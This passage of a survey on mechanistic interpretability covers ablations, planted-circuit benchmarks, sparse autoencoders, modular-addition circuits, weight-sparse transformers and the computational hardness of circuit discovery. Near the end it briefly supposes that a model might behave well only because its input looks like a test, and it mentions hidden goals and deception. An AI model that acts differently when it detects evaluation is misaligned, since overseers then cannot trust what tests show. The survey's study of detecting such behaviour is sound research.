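### From "this part matters" to "this part does X"

Many studies never form such a hypothesis. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, criticise researchers who locate components that affect a behaviour and treat the location as an explanation. Their example is factual recall in language models. Researchers had found that the middle MLP layers of a GPT model carry factual information, which suggested that a fact could be edited by changing those layers. Hase and colleagues then showed that intervening where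 a fact seems to be stored doesn't necessarily edit it effectively. Vilas and colleagues suspect that researchers misidentified what the layers do because nobody had set out, step by step, how the model produces its answer.

Vilas and colleagues describe a similar history in the study of speech. Neuroscientists knew for a long time which brain circuits process speech, but understood what the parts do only after theorists proposed steps that the computation might require. Vilas and colleagues draw the same lesson from projects to map the human brain's connections, which critics accuse of promising too much. They argue that even researchers who start from the parts make assumptions, because they have to choose which parts to study and what counts as a function. They think it is better to state those assumptions and test them.

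*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a part's causal relevance from its causal role. An ablation can establish that a part is relevant, but several accounts of what the part does may fit the same result. The rest of the system also reacts to the damage. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. Hu and colleagues argue that sudden silencing disturbs downstream circuits, so the immediate effect does not isolate what the region itself contributes.

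Language models can compensate for a disabled component within a single run. Rushing and Nanda found in 2024 that after they disabled an attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens), later components partly made up for the loss, by an amount that varied with the input. In an invented example, one head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later head adds nothing unless the first is disabled, when it adds 2. Disabling the first head lowers the score by only 1, so a researcher would underestimate its contribution by two-thirds. Disabling only the second head would change nothing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it has no connection with the task.

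Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a part performs, then predicting which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should not. Comparing interventions can also show how parts depend on one another. For example, while a mouse waits to make a planned movement, both halves of its brain have matching activity. When Li and colleagues briefly silenced this activity on one side, it soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the wait ended. It took both experiments to show that each side can restore the other's activity.

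Probes have a different problem because they can detect information that does not affect what the model does. Hu and colleagues cite work in which models encoded grammatical or other linguistic properties that their task did not require. A probe could read these properties accurately, but that accuracy is little evidence of how much the properties affect the output. The remedy is again to intervene by changing the information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

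### Planting a circuit in a network

To test whether such methods work, researchers need networks whose circuits they already know. They first made such networks by compiling them from programs. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns a program written in a simple language called RASP into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Whoever writes the program knows exactly what each component of the network does, much as a chip's designer does.

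Compiled transformers differ from trained ones, however, in that most of their weights and activations are zero and no unit does several jobs at once. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warned that features and algorithms found in compiled models may not generalise to naturally trained ones.

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained ordinary-looking transformers to run known programs. The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, has 86 models. For 85 of them the researchers started from a program compiled with Tracr, and for the last from a simplified circuit that other researchers had proposed for a language task. They assigned each step of a program to a component and trained the network to meet three demands:

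1. It gives the right answers.
2. Swapping the activations of an assigned component changes the answer exactly as the same swap changes it in the program.
3. Swapping the activations of any other component leaves the answer unchanged.

An earlier training method imposed only the first two demands, and components outside the planned circuit affected the answers. With the third demand added, the main models passed every swap in the validation tests.

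Even so, the planted answer is not certain. Replacing activations with zeros instead of swapping them made some components outside the circuit look important. In one model, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed 75% of the answers. Gupta and colleagues accept that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that researchers widely regard zeroing as unreliable.

They tested five methods that rank a network's connections by how likely each is to belong to the circuit. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than three of the other four methods. The remaining method, which estimates effects from gradients (how sensitive the output is to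 small changes), did about as well as ACDC.

Earlier tests had found no clear difference between ACDC and one of the methods it clearly beat here. Those tests relied mainly on circuits that people had found by hand, and such circuits may be wrong. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, Gupta and colleagues found components outside a well-known circuit that affected the model's answers more than some components inside it. Planting a known circuit in a model avoids this problem but can introduce others. The InterpBench models had unusually small gradients, probably because of how they were trained, which may have put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage.

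In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) extended the benchmark. They trained a network on models with known circuits and had it rank the connections in models it had not seen. On 16 such models, its median AUROC was 0.946. A second method, which needs no known circuits for training, reached 0.950.

These are high scores, but most connections in a network lie outside the circuit, so even a small error rate produces many false positives. The typical test model had about 262 connections, with 18 in the planted circuit. At an AUROC of 0.95, an average of 5% of the 244 connections outside the circuit, or about 12, rank above a true connection. Taking the top 18 connections as the circuit could therefore replace several true connections with false ones.

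There are also fewer known answers than it seems. Tan and colleagues tried to add 30 programs but could use only eight, because 21 of the trained models failed to reproduce their program's behaviour and one program took too long to compile. They also discarded 48 of the 84 InterpBench models they considered, because their circuits duplicated those in eight others. Each InterpBench model runs one small program, whereas a language model does many things with the same components. Gupta and colleagues suggest using the benchmark to rule methods out, since a method that fails on such simple models is unlikely to succeed on large ones.

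### When the scoring is wrong

Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real language models. Researchers therefore score a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well the model's output is preserved when they replace everything outside the circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the more faithful of two circuits of the same size also does better on new prompts. A circuit does better if it more often gives the same answer as the intact model or, in a task about comparing years, a correct answer.

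The researchers compared circuits for four language-model tasks and ten InterpBench tasks. Faithfulness scored the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of language-model circuits produced by four automatic methods, depending on the method. These rates come from replacing activations with ones from other prompts, the gentlest option. In a separate test on deliberately altered circuits, replacing activations with zeros gave much worse results. For the task about years, faithfulness then scored the worse circuit higher in 53.4% of pairs, slightly worse than chance.

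Some disagreement between the two measures is natural. Suppose a model favours "Mary" over "John" by 51% to 49%. A circuit that gives 49% and 51% has almost the same probabilities but answers "John", while one that gives 90% and 10% has very different probabilities but answers "Mary". Geng and colleagues acknowledge this, but many of the mistakes involved large losses of accuracy. In the zeroing test on years, the circuits wrongly ranked higher on faithfulness answered correctly about 26 percentage points less often than the alternatives.

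The likely cause is that, as in self-repair, the intervention changes how the remaining components behave. They receive unnatural inputs, so a circuit may score well because it handles those inputs rather than because it matches what the model normally does. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the normal signals, 96 of 100 mistakes disappeared. They had selected those 100 from persistent cases, so the result supports this explanation but doesn't show how much of the overall problem it accounts for.

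One limitation is that they also judged a circuit by its behaviour, that is, by its answers, rather than by how closely it matches the planted circuit. A circuit could do well by that standard while working differently inside from the planted one.

### Planted features

Circuits in InterpBench consist of whole attention heads and MLPs, which anyone can identify from the model's architecture, but the features in an attribution graph have to be found first. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders because the InterpBench models have too few features. Other researchers have tested autoencoders on artificial activations. They generate random directions to serve as the true features, add a few together to make each activation, and check whether an autoencoder recovers the directions from the sums.

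*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 features in activations of only 100 numbers each. It reports that three types of autoencoder accounted for 67% to 73% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth type, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one version of the test.

An autoencoder can rebuild activations well from the wrong features. Suppose the true features are one step east and one step north, and an activation combines 3 of the first with 1 of the second. An autoencoder might instead learn north-east (one step north and one east) and south-east (one step south and one east). It can reach the same point with 2 of north-east and 1 of south-east. Both learned features are wrong, even though the reconstruction is perfect and uses two features, the same number as the true combination.

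Training the autoencoder to use few features helps only if few true ones are active. If the activation is 2 of east alone, the true description needs one feature and the false one needs two, so this training favours the true one. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly finds, mathematically and in experiments, that autoencoders in general recover all the true features only when these are extremely sparse. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports a more encouraging result, in which its training algorithm recovered nearly all of 4,096 features, but each example combined only three of them.

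Features are harder to recover when some occur far more often than others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that autoencoders can then explain 71% of the variance while closely matching only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most frequent features. Someone checking a model for rare but dangerous behaviour would need the rare features, which the autoencoders mostly miss.

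The percentage also depends on how researchers count a match. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial activations, includes several measures, such as the share of an autoencoder's units that match different true features. If ten units all resembled the same feature, each could match it closely, but the autoencoder would have found only one of the true features. Researchers can also compare when a unit is active with when the true feature is active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes work by Chanin in which the setting that gave the most accurate directions did not also give the most accurate activity, so a researcher may have to choose between them.

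Some failures are unavoidable. The standard version of the benchmark has 16,384 true features, but the autoencoders in the benchmark's paper have 4,096 units, so they can match at most a quarter of the features. This mismatch is deliberate, because a real model may have more features than any autoencoder has units.

Artificial activations leave out much of what happens in a language model, so these percentages may not apply to Haiku. But they show that a low reconstruction error, such as the 21.7% average for Haiku's transcoder, is poor evidence that the features are right. Researchers also use other indirect scores to judge autoencoders on real models, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a way to test whether those scores are higher when an autoencoder recovers more of the planted features.

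### Clock-face addition, worked through

Small trained networks offer another kind of test. Researchers don't plant circuits in them, but can study them until very little is left to explain. The best-known example is a network that learned modular (clock-face) addition, in which numbers wrap around to 0 when they reach some limit *p*. With *p* = 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 5 + 4 makes 2.

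Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how such a network does this. It places the numbers evenly around a circle, so with *p* = 7, neighboring numbers are about 51.4 degrees apart. 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. Adding the angles gives 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9, the position of 2. The network adds angles using only the coordinates of the points, by multiplying sines and cosines according to the rule cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

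The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

score(*c*) = sum over a few values of *k* of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

Each *k* is a frequency, which is how many times the numbers wind around the circle. When *c* is the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of *p*, so every cosine equals 1. The scores for 5 + 4 with *p* = 7 are as follows.

| Possible answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
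|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| *k* = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to give 2 the highest score, but its neighbours score nearly as high. With two frequencies, the lead over the nearest rival grows from 0.38 to 1.60. The second frequency matters more when *p* is large. With *p* = 59 and *k* = 1 alone, the numbers on either side of the right answer would score 0.994, and a little noise could change the result.

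A person can check this explanation with a pocket calculator and use it to predict the network's scores, and it is much shorter than a list of the weights. Other researchers have found the same circular arrangement. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that report it and calls it a robust regularity.

### A clock or a pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues showed that similar networks can use the circle differently. They named the method above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates, which gives the point halfway between them, inside the circle. For 5 and 4, this point lies in the direction of 231.4 degrees. The network's MLP then doubles the angle to 462.9 degrees, which is again the position of 2.

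The halfway point is close to the edge of the circle when the two numbers are neighbours and close to the centre when they are nearly opposite. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formula for how this affects the Pizza's score. In the notation used here, the score for each frequency is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)|.

The two methods therefore make different predictions. When *p* = 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2, so a Clock network gives the same scores for both. In a Pizza network with *k* = 1, the scores are 0.90 times the Clock's for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 times for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite. Other frequencies can compensate, since at *k* = 2 the factor for 6 + 3 is 0.90. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes two measures that Zhong and colleagues used to tell the networks apart, one of which they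 called distance irrelevance.

Zhong and colleagues suggested that a network might learn the Pizza rather than the Clock because the Pizza needs only absolute values, which the simple units in an MLP can compute easily, while the Clock needs multiplication. Networks whose attention is fixed, so that it averages the two numbers whatever they are, used the Pizza.

A researcher who found a circle in one of these networks and assumed it was a Clock would have been wrong about the next step of the computation, even if every measurement of the circle was right. In the first account of the Pizza, Zhong and colleagues listed the MLP's outputs for all possible inputs and showed that it doubles the angle, but they didn't explain how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* then explained the MLP as approximating an integral, the area under a curve, by adding up many small pieces.

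A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), argues that both methods carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. In the ordinary theorem, the remainders from several divisions together identify one number. If a whole number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, it could be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. If it also leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8.

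The networks' clues are less exact. In a Pizza network with *p* = 59, one group of neurons uses a frequency of 15, so its pattern repeats about every 3.9 numbers (59/15). A neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the numbers four higher and four lower. Similarly, in the table above, the frequency *k* = 2 gives fairly high scores to 5 and 6, which *k* = 1 rules out.

Whether these networks have one algorithm or two therefore depends on the level of description. The shared account explains why both types need several frequencies, but predicting which sums a particular network answers with the least confidence still requires knowing whether it is a Clock or a Pizza. The shared account also came two years after the second algorithm was discovered, and it required many networks trained on one small arithmetic task where the right answer is known for every input.

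### Networks with few connections

Researchers can train a network that should be easier to explain, instead of trying to explain an ordinary one after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small models trained on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. With so few connections per neuron, a model can't easily spread a concept over many neurons or use one neuron for many unrelated tasks.

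They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as whether to end a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts as possible while keeping the error below a fixed level. The remaining circuits had on average about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and nine connections, so it can be drawn in full. An early MLP produces two signals. One is positive at any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes. The drawing shows why attention goes where it does, which an attribution graph does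 not, and its nodes and connections are parts of the model itself.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. In a text of ten tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1, so the model writes one closing bracket, and two give 0.2, so it writes two. In a text of 20 tokens, two opening brackets average only 0.1, so we would expect the model to write one closing bracket when it needs two.

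Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the complete sparse model would fail on long lists, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The sparse model also failed when an earlier comment contained an unmatched bracket, as they had expected. These results are stronger evidence for their explanation than the circuits' faithfulness, which they measured by replacing everything else in the model with averages, a procedure they admit is imperfect. The results are stronger because the researchers used the explanation to predict something new about the whole model, including on inputs unlike those they had used to find the circuit.

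The successes are still modest. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and explained each by hand in about a day. Only the first was isolated enough that they thought they might have understood it without knowing the task. The four main components of that circuit have 41 connections, nine of which belong to the circuit. The six main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and components left out of the simplified account have another 1,217.

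*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the work to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models have individually understandable roles, which was not true of the ordinary models it examined.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, both to train and to run, as an ordinary model of the same ability. They had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They hope to build a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and learn which circuit patterns to look for in larger systems.

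They also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, with a translation between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to write a single mark instead of a double one. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

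Training the sparse partner on a narrow but important behaviour, such as refusal or deception, would take less compute than covering everything a large model does. Gao and colleagues think this could help developers argue that a model is safe, but they have not tried it. They also accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

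## Does every network have one explanation short enough to understand?

Researchers could explain how a network does modular addition because the task follows a short rule. Recognising a cat or writing a helpful reply may not follow any such rule. Even where a short explanation exists, several may fit the network equally well, or finding one may take too long to be practical.

### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

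In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that students learn what those lines do. But the trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they understood how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

They attribute the difference to compressibility, meaning how much a description can shrink and still serve its purpose. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. People have tried for centuries to reduce Go to a set of rules, largely without success, because any short list leaves out rules that matter. If a game lasts 800 moves with 100 reasonable options at each, there are 10^1600 possible games. A discovery that rules out half of them leaves 5 × 10^1599, and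 narrowing them down to one would take about 5,300 such discoveries.

Much of the information in a capable network comes from the world, which is full of facts that don't follow from any principle. Lillicrap and Kording use balloons as an example. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and they know similar things about perhaps 30,000 other kinds of object. Researchers have compressed networks that classify photographs, but not easily below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people can't understand the compressed versions either.

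Lillicrap and Kording set a high standard for a meaningful description, which is that it should let a programmer write a capable network without training it. Since nobody could do this, they concluded that people best understand a trained network through its architecture, objective and learning rule. They presented this as the position in 2019 and allowed that someone might eventually understand a trained network, that someone might prove this impossible, or that only a superhuman AI might manage it.

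Hendrycks and Hiscott reach a similar conclusion in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They group AI models with the weather and the brain as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through many weak connections. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracking individual molecules. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. Reducing the model to such an explanation would mean compressing it by more than a billion to one. If that were possible, they argue, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model.

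They also point out that compression discards unusual cases first, and that dangerous behaviour may be among them. As evidence, they cite a study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, in which researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task. When the researchers changed the task's format slightly, those components accounted for less of the model's performance.

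### Long systems with short explanations

The 6502 is a counterexample to part of this argument. One sentence can describe how it fetches, decodes and carries out instructions. Nobody could build the chip from that sentence, but the description is true and useful. An engineer can explain each lower level, down to the gates, just as briefly, so the whole explanation is long but each step is short enough to keep in mind. Similarly, nobody can shorten a telephone directory's list of a million numbers, but anyone can explain how to look one up.

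Lillicrap and Kording's argument therefore gives reason to doubt that a short description could replace a trained network, but less reason to doubt that one could explain how the network stores and uses its facts. The distinction matters less to someone looking for rare failures, because the failure may be in one of the million entries rather than in the procedure for looking them up.

Engineers designed the 6502's hierarchy, but a trained network has one only if training produces it. There is some reason to expect this, because a network with limited room and many tasks should tend to reuse parts. Suppose a model is given any of 1,000 cities in 50 states and has to name the state's capital. It could memorise 1,000 answers, or it could learn each city's state and each state's capital, which makes 1,050 facts. But if it also has to name the governor, the flower and seven other things about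 the state, memorising takes 10,000 answers and the two-step method only 1,500 facts.

The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku fit this reasoning, since the features for naming a capital worked for California as well as Texas. But Haiku also had a direct connection from Dallas to "Austin", so training had not removed the duplicate route. Reuse also makes parts harder to interpret one at a time. For example, someone who tests only three games can easily mistake a transistor that every program uses for a Donkey Kong transistor.

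*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a reply to sceptics published on a Stanford site, makes a more general case for optimism. It argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists have not given up on living things. The comparison is fair with regard to access to data, but the 6502 is also closed, deterministic and built by people, and the methods that Jonas and Kording tried on it still failed.

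Explanations can also be short if they cover less. To explain why the model answered "Austin" on one occasion, a researcher needs only one fact about Dallas and one about Texas, however many other facts the model contains. An attribution graph provides this kind of explanation. But an explanation of one answer may not hold for the next, so the objection from unusual cases still applies.

### One network, many explanations

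A small example shows how several explanations can fit the same network. The sum digit of a one-bit adder is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, an operation called exclusive or (XOR). Suppose a network computes this with two units. Unit P adds the inputs, and unit Q gives the amount by which their total exceeds 1, or 0 if it doesn't. The network then calculates P − 2Q and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5.

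| Inputs | P | Q | P − 2Q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two different explanations correctly predict every answer the network gives. A logician might conclude that P means "at least one input is on", Q means "both are on", and the network answers 1 when P is true and Q is false. An accountant might conclude that P counts the ones and the network subtracts two whenever there is a carry.

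Swapping activations doesn't separate the two explanations if the researcher looks only at the final answer. Suppose she runs the network on 0 and 1 but copies in P's value from the run on 1 and 1. P becomes 2, Q stays at 0, and the result is 2. The logician and the accountant both predict a final answer of 1, the accountant because 2 is above 0.5. The raw result of 2 favours the accountant's explanation. An input outside the normal range does too. Given 2 and 0, the network calculates 2 − 2 = 0, but the logician wrongly expects 1 because one input is on and the other is off.

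The circuit can also be ambiguous. Suppose the network has a second copy of P, called P′, and calculates P + P′ − 4Q. All the answers remain correct if a researcher removes either copy, but not if she removes both. The circuit made of P and Q is then as small and accurate as the one made of P′ and Q, so she can't choose between them by size.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked for such ambiguities systematically, using networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. Researchers usually either find a circuit and then interpret it, or start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network where it fits, and the team tried both. In one network trained on XOR, they found 85 circuits that gave perfect answers, with an average of more than 500 possible interpretations each. When they started from algorithms, more than one algorithm fitted the network, and a single algorithm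 could fit it in several places.

Some of these interpretations may differ in ways that no researcher would care about, such as whether a unit stands for "both" or for "not both" with the sign reversed. It is also unclear how the numbers would change in a large language model, because nobody can list all the candidate explanations for one. A large model has more spare components, which should allow more circuits, but it also has to get far more answers right, which should rule some out.

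In the crab, many settings produce the same rhythm, whereas here many explanations fit a single set of weights. How much that matters depends on what the explanation is for. A researcher who only wants to predict or change the network's answers to ordinary inputs can use any explanation that passes the tests. One who wants to know what the network will do in a new situation has to choose between explanations that agree on everything tested so far. More detailed predictions can help, as they did with the two methods for modular addition, which give the same answers but with different levels of confidence on particular sums.

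### The cost of finding a circuit

Checking every possible circuit becomes impossible as networks grow. Each unit can be either in or out of a circuit, so a network of 20 units has about a million possible circuits, and one of 300 units has about 2 × 10^90.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) investigated whether a cleverer method could avoid the search. They defined many versions of the task for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). The circuit must preserve the network's answer on one input in local versions and on all inputs in global versions. For each version, they tried to prove either that a fast method exists or that the task belongs to a class that computer scientists consider intractable.

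Many versions of the problem are NP-hard, meaning they are at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Some global versions are harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit can take a very long time. With 20 inputs that can each be 0 or 1, a simple check has to cover about a million combinations. Adolfi and colleagues prove that several kinds of approximation are also intractable, so settling for a nearly smallest circuit doesn't help in general. Many of the tasks stay hard even when the network is restricted, for example to a limited number of layers.

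Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) argued in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* that this kind of difficulty would remain even if researchers overcame every other obstacle to studying a system. If so, complete access to a model's weights provides the kind of data that researchers lack for the worm, but doesn't solve the problem of computing an explanation from it.

Hardness results of this kind concern the worst case. Sudoku, extended to grids of any size, belongs to the same family of hard problems, yet a computer solves a newspaper puzzle in a fraction of a second. The proofs show only that, if the usual belief is right, no fast method solves every possible Sudoku grid, and none finds the smallest circuit in every possible network. Trained networks may be easier than the worst case, as newspaper puzzles are, but the proofs don't settle this. Benchmarks with planted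 circuits provide some evidence about typical networks, though only about small ones.

The results also don't rule out short explanations. Any network that gives an answer has a smallest circuit that preserves that answer, even if no one can find the circuit. Finding it quickly would not make it readable, because the smallest circuit for some tasks might contain millions of parts.

Adolfi and colleagues also identify easier tasks, such as finding a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which works but contains at least one known unit whose removal breaks it. Suppose a network has 1,000 units, gives the right answer with all of them, and fails with none. A researcher puts the units in some order and removes the first 500. If the answer is still right, removing the rest in order must break the network somewhere in the remaining 500. Otherwise, the break lies somewhere in the first 500. She keeps halving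 the range, and after about ten tests she has a working circuit and a unit whose removal breaks it. This method is guaranteed to finish quickly, but the other units in the circuit may be unnecessary, so the result lacks most of what made the smallest circuit attractive.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees and cites the hardness results among its starting points.

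### Measuring an explanation by the work it saves

If several explanations fit a network, researchers need a way to compare them that doesn't depend on how convincing each one sounds. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes using each explanation to prove that the network is accurate. The better someone understands a network, the less calculation the proof should need.

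They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time. The networks paid more attention to larger numbers and copied whatever they attended to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4. For the numbers 10, 13, 17 and 20, the 20 gets about 98% of the attention. If the 17 were a 19, the 20 would get only about 77%, which is usually still enough.

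One can prove how accurate such a network is without understanding it, by running it on all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) sequences. A shorter proof uses the network's structure to skip most of these runs. For each sequence, Gross and colleagues considered simpler sequences made from the same numbers, with at most three different numbers in each. They showed that if a network of this type gets all the simpler sequences right, it must get the original right too. Still shorter proofs use the account of attention and copying. A proof has to assume that whatever it leaves unexplained does the most possible harm.

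| What the proof uses | Calculations needed | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs every sequence | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's division into separate paths | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| The account of attention and copying as well | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same account, without a refinement in how errors combine | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less calculation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. As the proofs get shorter still, the guarantees weaken quickly, and some of the group's 102 proof strategies guaranteed almost nothing. This happened because the shorter proofs depended more on a slightly wrong account of how the networks worked, while the networks themselves were as accurate as before. Among proofs that treated attention as depending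 only on the size of each number, the guarantee was generally better for networks in which this was closer to the truth. So a proof's length reflects how simple an explanation is, and the strength of its guarantee reflects how accurate the explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which sets out the virtues of a good explanation and assesses interpretability methods against them, finds compact proofs promising because they take many of these virtues into account.

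The method works poorly when small errors follow no pattern. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.8, and ten parts of a network each add an unexplained error of 0.1 in one direction or the other. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.3. But a proof has to allow for all ten errors going against the right answer, and their total of 1.0 would exceed the lead. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified several of their network's matrices separately. They suspect that many networks have no short, readable explanation for why the errors don't accumulate. If they are right, some networks may lack a short explanation even when people know their main algorithm.

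The networks in the study had one layer and no MLPs, and the group acknowledges that it learned nothing fundamentally new from the proofs about how the networks worked. Later studies have extended the method somewhat. Wu and colleagues (2024) used it to check an explanation of networks that had learned the operations of mathematical groups, and a team that overlapped with this one produced the explanation of MLPs as approximating an integral. All of these tasks have simple mathematical definitions. It isn't clear what one would prove about a chatbot, since nobody has a formal definition of a good answer.

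### What to look for instead

Researchers who accept these difficulties disagree about what to aim for. The most ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer networks completely. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues that this project is still viable, and cites the sparse-model work by Gao and colleagues as progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. Its main practical argument is that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to find out why a model behaves as it does. This is most valuable when two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, a model might behave well in a test because it is disposed to behave well generally, or because its input looks like a test. Its answers would be the same in either case, so a researcher needs other evidence to tell which explanation is right.

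Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to work from the top down instead, using representation engineering. This means looking for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthening or weakening those patterns. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. Their best evidence is that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the overall organisation matters more than any single part. A safety engineer may also only need to detect or suppress a property, which is possible without knowing how the network computes it.

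Lillicrap and Kording had already questioned a similar analogy, between brains and gases. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its molecules are interchangeable and keep no lasting trace of their past. Brain cells may each be unique and retain effects of events from early in life. The weights of a trained network are more like the cells, since each one holds a trace of the training data. A few summary quantities might still predict some of the network's behaviours well, but their success in physics doesn't guarantee it.

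Lillicrap and Kording think it is better to study how a system learns. Their strongest argument is that this knowledge is more useful. Someone who has only the weights of a trained network can do little except run it on the task it already performs, while someone who knows the architecture, the objective and the learning rule can build variants for new tasks and predict some of the consequences. They recommend the same change of emphasis for neuroscience, partly because the genome limits how complicated the brain's initial plan can be. Human DNA holds at most about six billion bits, and only some of those concern the brain.

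An account of training explains why networks of a given kind tend to acquire certain abilities. It helps less with questions about one particular network, because the same training process can produce different results. When Lappalainen and colleagues trained models of the fly's visual system with identical wiring on the same task, one type of cell detected upward motion in some models and downward motion in others. Someone worried about a specific model's hidden goals would still have to examine that model.

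In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had been one of the best-known groups pursuing reverse engineering, made the most discussed change of course. Nanda (2025), who leads the team, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved to solving practical safety problems with partial understanding. He wrote that progress on ambitious reverse engineering had been disappointing, both in his group and elsewhere, and that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over many steps.

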